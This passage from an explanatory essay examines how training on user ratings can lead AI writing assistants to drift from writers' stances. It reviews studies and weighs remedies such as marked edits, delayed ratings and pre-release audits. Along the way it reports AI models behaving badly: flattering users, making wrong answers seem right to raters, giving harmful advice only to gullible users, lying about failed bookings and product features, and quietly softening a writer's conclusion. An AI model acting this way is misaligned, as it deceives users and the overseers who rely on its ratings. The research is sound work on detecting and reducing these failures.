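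One of the paper's examples is a recommender system whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the system's objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and nothing is left for the other two. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

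Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective includes. This stronger result has three conditions:

- **Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.** Technically, the set of possible states at least as good as any given level must be compact. One way to satisfy this is for each attribute to matter less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it increases.
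- **At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.**
- **The system keeps optimising without limit.**

An AI editor meets these conditions only in part. It can usually fix a sentence's grammar without changing its meaning. A conflict between better writing and fidelity is more plausible in a short letter, where each reservation takes up words and makes the argument less direct. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far training changes it.

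The result is still a reason for caution when the covariance is zero. Drift may be unrelated to reward among the edits a model writes today, but avoiding drift could conflict with increasing reward once the model has made all the easy improvements to its prose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid these losses by regularly updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most, as long as the system wastes no resources and doesn't change too much between updates. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but only after people had noticed the flattery. People who don't notice that letters are getting softer won't know that the objective needs updating.

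### Early evidence on human feedback

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found evidence that preference data could teach models to agree too much. It described pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. The features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters (72%). Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

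The qualification "other things being equal" matters because training responds to the total covariance between agreement and ratings. If replies that agree with the user also tend to be less truthful, and people reward truth, the two effects could cancel out. The positive effect of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that training on the data would make a model more sycophantic.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training can also make people worse at rating, because models become better at making wrong answers seem right. People spent about 150 hours judging the correctness of answers that models gave before and after RLHF. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

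Something similar could happen with drift. Suppose 10% of a model's edits blatantly change the writer's conclusion and 20% change it subtly. Users rate down the blatant changes but miss the subtle ones, so training makes blatant changes a tenth as likely relative to all other edits. Blatant changes fall to about 1% of edits, while subtle changes rise to 22%. Complaints drop by nearly 90%, but total drift falls only from 30% to 23%, and users miss almost all of the drift that remains.

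Williams and colleagues studied training on thumbs ratings by having language models play the users and supply the ratings, since repeated training on real people would have been expensive and potentially unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that usually behaved safely. They trained this chatbot on the conversations with the most strongly positive and negative ratings, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft when users rewarded encouragement, and agreed with political views, however extreme.

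In one version, only 2% of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give it to them and behaved well with almost everyone else. The covariance formula helps to explain this, because it applies separately to each kind of request. Suppose 98 users rate harmful advice one point lower than good advice, and two rate it one point higher. If users' messages distinguish the two groups, training can increase harmful advice to the two who reward it. Yet harmful advice is rated 0.96 points lower on average, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its ratings discouraged harm.

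Drift could concentrate in the same way among people who are less likely to notice it. Some people check an edited letter line by line, while others rarely reread it or find it hard to judge because they are writing in a second language. A model that could tell them apart might learn to edit faithfully only for the people who check.

Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language did not detect the problem in the 2% version, where the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. But in the booking simulation, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

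These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. The researchers instructed the simulated users to behave this way, and described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent. They found similar effects when they didn't tell the chatbot that these users were gullible, and in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, though all of these models are small and old by current standards.

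### Newer measurements of agreement

More recent studies have found that preference data rewards agreement only in some situations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is a reasonable preference for agreement when the user is right.

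Shapira and colleagues found similar variation in reward models. They used factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they collected 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the user scored higher on average.

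They then tested whether this difference predicted the effect of selection. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the covariance result, although the scores came from replies a model had been told to write, either agreeing or correcting, and these may be more clear-cut than the replies it would give without such instructions.

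The analysis also shows why counting wins can mislead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one lopsided defeat can outweigh several narrow victories. Suppose agreeable replies win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The formula converts a 60% win rate into a lead of 0.41 points and a 1% win rate into a deficit of 4.60. Agreeable replies end up about 0.1 points behind on average, even though they usually win. Flattery sometimes goes absurdly wrong, which gives raters a chance to penalize it heavily, but they rarely get that chance when a reply softens "drop the plan" to "delay the plan".

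Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing the unwanted behaviour. In the example where softened edits score half a point more, deducting half a point from each softened edit would keep their share at 30%. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect softened edits, and the ratings don't provide one.

### A preference model that made little difference

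Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing a leading company's training signal. They tested a preference model on replies that could disempower users, for example by making a value judgement for them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each reply as disempowering or not.

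The preference model was the same size as Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had it choose the best reply from increasingly large sets, up to all 32. The share of disempowering replies changed little. For comparison, they calculated the results for two artificial selectors, one that always chose a disempowering reply when it could and one that always avoided them.

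The formula predicts a flat result when the average covariance is close to zero. If the preference model had consistently scored disempowering replies higher, choosing from larger sets would have made them more common. The preference model therefore didn't make the behaviour worse, but it didn't correct it either, even though Anthropic had trained it to score replies on more than users' immediate approval.

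The average could still hide large effects in both directions. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies in half of the conversations and penalised them equally in the other half, the overall line would be flat. Shapira and colleagues found such a mixture when they grouped questions by which replies scored higher.

Labelling errors would also flatten the line. Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies that had no apparent difference between them. If it mislabelled 20% of replies at random, any measured rise or fall would be only 60% as large as the real one.

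The test also can't show what would happen if a company trained directly on thumbs ratings. Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, but the preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness, which may have counteracted any such preference. Selecting from 32 replies reveals little about rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in every 1,000 replies will appear in only about 3% of the sets, whereas long training could gradually make it common. The artificial conversations were chosen to provoke disempowering replies, so they aren't much like a request to fix the grammar in a letter.

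### How much drift comes from ratings?

Röttger and colleagues think AI assistance most likely distorts writing because developers train models to please human raters, who may prefer replies that seem informed, confident or upbeat. They didn't test this. The three models they studied behaved similarly, which fits this explanation, but the models could also have learned the same habits from similar text before anyone rated their answers.

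Comparing models before and after preference training separates these causes better. In the comparison by Bhatia and colleagues, training on example answers had the most influence on a model's stance, and the choice of examples mattered. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a collection of artificial examples, 67% were supportive. A small Llama model became much more neutral about immigration after training on WildChat, but more supportive after training on Alpaca.

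Ordinary preference data had a smaller effect, but it was not always negligible. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with one training method, 0.27 with another and 0.01 with the third.

The researchers also created preference data in which the two answers took opposite sides. They used it in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. When the preferred answers were supportive, this raised the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 0.53. A reinforcement-learning method with a penalty for moving away from the starting model barely changed that probability, but weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Both parts of Cov(d, r)/β therefore seem to matter in practice. Preferences can change a model's stance if the data contains a clear difference in stance and the penalty is weak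 enough.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained each pretrained model further on example answers only, then compared it with the version Google had released. The two versions behaved similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests and cheating at programming tasks, and on a sample of real users' prompts. The team was surprised, and warned against assuming that the same holds for other companies' models.

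*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looked for sycophancy in training data by identifying a direction in models' internal activity associated with it, then measuring how far different examples pointed along that direction. Two collections of example answers about mathematics scored about 0.07, while one collection of preference data scored 0.024. But worked maths problems are unlikely to contain much flattery, so the measure may partly reflect a cooperative tone.

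Ratings can still contribute to the problem, because they can also influence the example answers. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. A new model that imitates them can pick up habits that raters rewarded in the older one, even if nobody rates the new model's replies. Preference training also sometimes increases sycophancy. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

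Reward models also have their own leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They posed questions that called for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and compared the scores the models gave every possible word. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

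The gap appeared even when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preferences in the same way. It narrowed with more data, and around 100,000 comparisons largely removed it for Llama and Gemma, but a gap remained between these and a third family, Qwen, after a similar amount of training. One-word answers differ greatly from edited letters, but the finding suggests that when people's choices contain no information about some value, the reward model won't necessarily be neutral about it. Its scores may instead reflect its original training text, producing a positive or negative covariance that no rater intended.

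The written guidelines that companies train models to follow can also cause drift. If a company tells its model to be balanced on controversial subjects, the model may make a one-sided essay more neutral whether or not raters like neutral essays. The company might defend neutrality when someone asks for the model's opinion, but it is a mistake when someone asks for help expressing their own.

The evidence that ratings fail to remove drift is therefore stronger than the evidence that they create most of it. To measure how much drift the ratings add, researchers could have the same model edit the same letters after each stage of its training, then repeat the final stage without the ratings. Comparisons so far have mostly tested how models answer questions, which Tsirtsis and colleagues found to be an imperfect guide to how they edit.

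## Which kinds of feedback would register drift, and what do they cost?

To reduce drift, a developer needs a signal that gets worse when an assistant changes "drop the plan" to "delay the plan". The best-tested option is a model that predicts what stance readers will see in a text. In one experiment, using it roughly halved how much writers' opinions were exaggerated, but writers liked the results less. Other options include more specific questions, displayed edits, delayed ratings, disclosure of the assistant's values and independent audits. Most are easier to introduce, but there is weaker evidence that they would reduce drift.

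### Asking narrower questions

The retired teacher could say separately whether she likes how the letter is written, whether it sounds like her, and whether it asks the council for what she wants, instead of giving the whole letter one thumbs-up.

Asking separate questions can reveal changes that a general rating misses. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write professional documents with and without AI suggestions. With AI, people's sense that the text was their own fell by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the text's quality stayed about the same. However, everyone wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI, so the type of document could explain some of the fall.

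Asking about ownership or voice still doesn't measure whether the text keeps the writer's stance. Half of the participants received suggestions tailored to a sample of their own writing. This restored about 0.43 points of ownership, and people used about five percentage points more of the AI's text. A developer who trained a model on answers to "Does this sound like you?" might therefore produce an assistant that imitates the teacher's voice while still changing her conclusion. The teacher might then check its edits less carefully.

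People seem better at checking concrete content than style. The participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* felt that their edited drafts matched their style even when a style embedding still detected many AI patterns, but they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. A question about stance should be similarly concrete. The chatbot could ask the teacher before editing what she wants the council to do, and ask her afterwards what the new letter requests. If the answers differ, the letter has drifted or she has changed her mind. But answering two questions may take her longer than the edit.

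Many users would skip the questions, since so few click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company could ask only a small random sample of users, as social media platforms do with their surveys. It could also look for complaints in users' next messages. Nam and colleagues found that about 83% of developers' messages to a coding assistant followed one of its replies, so those messages could contain a reaction to the reply. A message like "Put my ending back" would be excellent evidence of drift, but only someone who had noticed the change would write it. Even people who notice a problem can struggle to describe it. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), one chatbot user said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".

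### Showing people what changed

If the chatbot marks its edits, the teacher doesn't have to find them herself. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an early editor that underlines a language model's suggested changes in the document so the writer can accept or dismiss each one. A developer would also learn more from a dismissed edit than from a thumbs-down on the whole letter.

People don't always check the marked edits carefully, though. In a test of another editor, *TreeWriter* (2026), one participant said highlighted changes saved time when comparing versions. But many said they often accepted the AI's suggestions without inspecting them closely, even though the software asked them to confirm each change.

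Showing how much the AI has written can also discourage people from using it. In *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people wrote a story in four short sessions. In some sessions, the software coloured the AI's contributions and displayed its share of the work as a percentage. With this display alone, people rated their ability to tell their own contributions from the AI's at 5.95 out of 7, compared with 5.00 without it. They also used the AI 2.4 times a session instead of 3.0. Some became anxious about the percentage and avoided help to keep it favourable. The display had no significant effect on their sense of creative control, but the study was far too small to detect a modest one. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes an earlier system in which tracking the source of each passage increased writers' sense of control and ownership, so the anxiety may depend on the design.

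The percentage of text changed is also a poor guide to drift, because one changed word in the teacher's final request matters more than a rewritten greeting. Knowing that an AI wrote something also doesn't necessarily make people edit it more deeply. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people edited abstracts written by humans or by AI. Among editors with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract was AI-written cut the share of restructuring edits by 16.1 percentage points and raised the share of word substitutions by 18.8 points. Word substitutions are unlikely to repair an argument that has lost its main reason.

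Software could highlight only the changes that affect the writer's position, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 2% of edited letters have a changed conclusion, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 5% of the faithful letters. Out of 1,000 letters, it would flag 18 with changed conclusions and 49 faithful ones. Users who see nearly three false alarms for every real one will probably learn to dismiss them.

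Marked edits also require a draft from the user. If the teacher had asked the chatbot to write the letter from scratch, there would be nothing to mark.

### Choosing the most faithful draft

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the AI itself could exaggerate less. They recruited 769 new writers, who each gave their views on three political proposals, and 2,543 readers. The AI always worked from a writer's list of reasons, because this had produced the most exaggeration in the main study. Each writer received one ordinary AI paragraph and one from each of two methods meant to preserve the writer's stance.

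The ordinary paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did, on a 100-point scale. The first method added 113 words to the AI's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. This may have helped a little, but the shift was still 6.2 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found something similar in personal stories. Models made narrators sound more distant from events and removed words that spelled out causes, whether asked to "improve" the story or only to "rewrite" it.

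The second method used two reward models, trained on the readers' ratings from the main study:

1. One predicted the stance that readers would see in an AI paragraph, from 0 to 100.
2. The other predicted, from the writer's list of reasons, the stance that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. This prediction served as the unaided baseline.
3. The AI wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs, and the software selected the one whose predicted extremity best matched the baseline.

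This cut the shift to 3.4 points, less than half its previous size. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Röttger and colleagues think preference fell because the method also removed qualities that writers liked. Writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). When the software selected less extreme paragraphs, the AI's boost to apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9% and to apparent knowledge by 16.7%. The AI's effect generally shrank more for qualities that were more closely correlated with extremity.

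The earlier calculation about choosing the most confident of several drafts did not show whether confidence and extremity are linked only across writers. Here the software chose between drafts of the same opinion, and reducing extremity still reduced confidence, so the two also seem to be linked within the model's own writing.

The way the AI produced the candidates could also explain part of the fall in preference. The researchers asked the model for several varied answers at once, which may yield slightly worse paragraphs than asking for one. Showing some writers a randomly chosen candidate would reveal how much of the fall came from selecting for fidelity.

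The selection rule has a weakness that matters for the teacher. It compares how far each paragraph is from the middle of the scale:

mismatch = |predicted stance of AI paragraph − 50| − |predicted stance of writer's paragraph − 50|

The software multiplies the size of the mismatch by 0.688 if the AI paragraph is more extreme and by 0.448 if it is more moderate, then picks the paragraph with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers objected to each kind of change.

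Suppose the teacher's own letter would score 20, where 0 is complete opposition to closing the street. A candidate that scores 10 is 10 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 6.9. A candidate that scores 34 is 14 points too moderate but gets a penalty of 6.3, so the software ranks the softer letter higher even though it is further from hers. A letter that scores 80, in favour of the closure, gets no penalty because 80 and 20 are equally far from 50. An AI that has read her reasons would rarely write such a letter, but the rule would not prevent it. Comparing the two predicted stances directly would avoid this problem.

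The predictions are also too rough to guarantee that any one letter is faithful. On average, the two reward models were wrong by 6.15 and 9.28 points, more than the 4-point reduction they achieved. Such errors can largely cancel out across thousands of letters. But a model trained heavily on these predictions might learn to exploit the errors, which is much harder when the predictions are used only to choose from ten candidates. The method is also expensive to extend, because other subjects and countries might need new ratings. The existing ratings cover 10,008 paragraphs about British politics, each rated by about ten readers.

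The software might recover some of the lost approval by first discarding candidates that are too far from the writer's stance, then choosing the clearest of the rest. Nobody has tested how much clarity this would preserve.

### Waiting for the outcome

When someone rates a chatbot's advice straight away, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot has just influenced. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased to hear that a cheap one has it. If it doesn't, the customer finds out only after buying it.

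One solution is to have customers rate the service after they know the outcome. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the researchers had a language model play the customer, decide what to buy, simulate what happened next and then rate the service. The outcome depended on the product's actual features, so the chatbot could no longer gain by lying about them.

The researchers trained small Llama models on either immediate or hindsight ratings, then tested two of them with 200 people. They scored each person's benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

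| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that delayed ratings can reveal a problem that immediate ratings miss, at least when the problem eventually becomes obvious.

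Value drift may never become obvious. The people in the experiment learned whether a television had 8K resolution, which is a yes-or-no fact. To simulate the result of the teacher's letter, however, a model would have to predict what the councillor concludes from it and determine whether that matches what the teacher wanted. If the model treats "drop the plan" and "delay the plan" as the same kind of opposition, it will simulate a success and the letter will get a good rating. It might also simulate a polite reply from the council that doesn't reveal the misunderstanding.

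Liang and colleagues prove that showing an evaluator more of what happens later brings their choices closer to those of someone who has seen everything, assuming the evaluator can recognise how good each outcome is. They also found that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When a small Llama model simulated outcomes for its own training, the average benefit in simulated tests was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a much larger model simulated them. They argue that errors do little harm if they are unrelated to what the chatbot tells the customer. With drift, the errors could be related to what the model writes, because a model that softens a conclusion while editing may also overlook the softening when it plays the councillor.

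Simulated hindsight would be more useful if it showed the teacher how a reader might summarise her letter. She would recognise the summary "This resident will accept the plan once the buses improve" as wrong, even if she had missed the edit that caused it.

Collecting real delayed ratings is possible but intrusive. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations. The extension asked them to rate a conversation again when a related email later appeared in their Gmail, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust in the answer changed in 40 of the 71 conversations they rated twice, and fell in 32 of those 40. The average fall was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four qualities changed significantly. With only eight people, one or two unusual users could have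 produced the fall in trust.

One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. The teacher has no one at the council to tell her how her letter came across. The extension also had to read people's chats and emails. It kept their browsing history on their own computers unless they agreed to share it, but one participant still found the research "a bit personal".

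### Telling users about the assistant's values

An approach that takes fewer resources is to tell people what values an assistant has so they can allow for them. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They put the answers in a bar chart, then asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with autocomplete suggestions from the same model. The topics included a favourite food and a request for leave from work.

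The AI supplied 36.4% of the final text in the control group and 23.8% in the group that saw the chart before anything else about values. Two other groups answered the same survey questions before seeing the chart, and one of them also saw their own answers next to the AI's. Neither relied on the AI significantly less than the control group did. The average reduction across the three groups that saw the chart was 20%.

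The evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. The control group answered the survey before writing, while the group with the large reduction answered it afterwards. The two groups therefore differed in two ways, and answering the survey first could have affected how people wrote. It is fairer to compare the control group with the group that answered the survey and then saw only the AI's chart, and that reduction wasn't significant. The main test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

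Relying less on an AI also does not necessarily reduce drift. If the AI's share of the teacher's letter fell from a third to a quarter, that quarter could still include the ending. The chart may also have described the suggestions poorly. Gao and colleagues found that most suggestions were neutral on the values the chart listed, and Tsirtsis and colleagues had found that models' stated opinions only moderately predict how they edit.

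The teacher would learn more from a measurement of the edits. She could read in a notice, for example, that the assistant tends to move letters about transport policy four points towards support. General warnings about drift have failed to change what writers do, so even this notice might not help unless it also identified the affected sentence. It would at least describe the problem she faces, though someone would have to run an audit to produce it.

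### Auditing a model before release

An audit doesn't depend on users noticing anything. An independent organisation could give a new model a large set of human drafts to edit, have readers judge the writers' stances in the original and edited versions without knowing which is which, and allow the release only if the shift is small enough.

The number of texts this requires depends on the size of the shift. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their main study. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift that large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If different people write the AI-assisted and unassisted texts, the usual formula is:

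texts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 4.5² ≈ 480

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The audit would need about 960 texts in total.

Comparing each draft with an edited version of the same draft is more efficient, because differences between authors largely cancel out. The audit then needs 480 × (1 − r) pairs, where r is the correlation between the ratings of the two versions. That is about 240 pairs, or 480 texts, if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than 100 pairs if it is 0.8.

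In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, each text had about ten readers and each reader rated ten texts. At that rate, 480 texts would need about 480 readers, which a company that trains leading models can afford. The cost grows quickly if the auditor wants more detail. Checking 20 subjects separately would take 20 times as many texts, and detecting a 2-point shift instead of a 4.5-point one would take about five times as many.

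An average can also miss rare but serious changes. If a model reverses the conclusion of one letter in 100, moving that letter by 60 points, the average changes by only 0.6 points. An auditor would need to read about 300 edited letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the auditor should report results separately for writers who started on each side.

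A model shouldn't pass just because the audit found no significant drift, since a company could then pass by testing very few letters. It is safer to require evidence that the shift is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 4.5 points, the measured shift is 1 point and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25. With 240 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 4.2 points, so the model passes. With 50 pairs, it runs up to about 7.9, so the auditor would have to test more letters before approving the release.

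Human judges will not always agree on what counts as a change. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models were told to reword claims without changing their meaning. The annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Readers can instead estimate the writer's stance on a scale from 0 to 100, which avoids a yes-or-no decision about each text but can still miss a change in the writer's reasons.

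The auditor would have to keep the drafts secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their models to do well on those particular letters. The audit should also test the product people use. Digital Content Next's *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (2026) reports on research showing that small changes to a model's instructions can significantly alter the messages people receive. A company could therefore pass the audit and introduce drift a week later by changing the chatbot's standing instructions.

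### Who would ship a more faithful assistant?

Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to reduce these distortions unless someone can do it without making the writing less appealing. A company that A/B tested their two versions would see preference for the AI's writing fall by ten percentage points. If it didn't measure drift, it would see no benefit to offset that loss.

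Some writers would also have a reason to choose the less faithful assistant even if they understood what it did. AI assistance made writers more trusted and more persuasive, especially when it greatly changed readers' impressions of them. A job applicant might therefore be glad to seem more confident than they are. But if every applicant does this, employers can learn very little from confidence in a cover letter, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that some employers may already be looking for other evidence. Applicants would then be no better off, but anyone who went back to a faithful assistant would look hesitant beside the rest.

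Organisations that lose money through mistakes are more promising customers for accurate assistants. A law firm could face such a loss if an assistant reworded a client's refusal as reluctance. The firm chooses the software for its staff, so it can put accuracy ahead of how much they enjoy using it. Published audit results would let such customers compare products and give developers a reason to compete on fidelity.

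A company could also refuse to launch models that cause too much drift. OpenAI decided after the GPT-4o update that behaviour problems can block a release even when users seem to like the model, and it could apply the same rule to models whose edits change people's conclusions. A legal limit would apply to every company, so none would lose users to a less careful rival by complying. But regulators would have to decide how much change is acceptable, and they could easily set a limit that stops people from getting help to make a letter more forceful when they want to.

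The people who receive the writing can partly protect themselves. The council could ask residents to tick a box saying whether they support the street closure, oppose it or would accept it under certain conditions. The councillor would then count the teacher's answer instead of guessing her position from her letter. Adding the question would take almost no effort, although it wouldn't restore any reasons the chatbot had removed.

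Developers could start with requests where preserving the user's views is likely to reduce the quality of the writing least. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the AI wrote whole paragraphs from lists of reasons, so making them less extreme could easily make them less clear. But when someone asks only for a grammar check, the assistant can usually fix the sentences and leave the conclusion alone. The teacher would then have got a smoother letter that still told the council to drop the plan.
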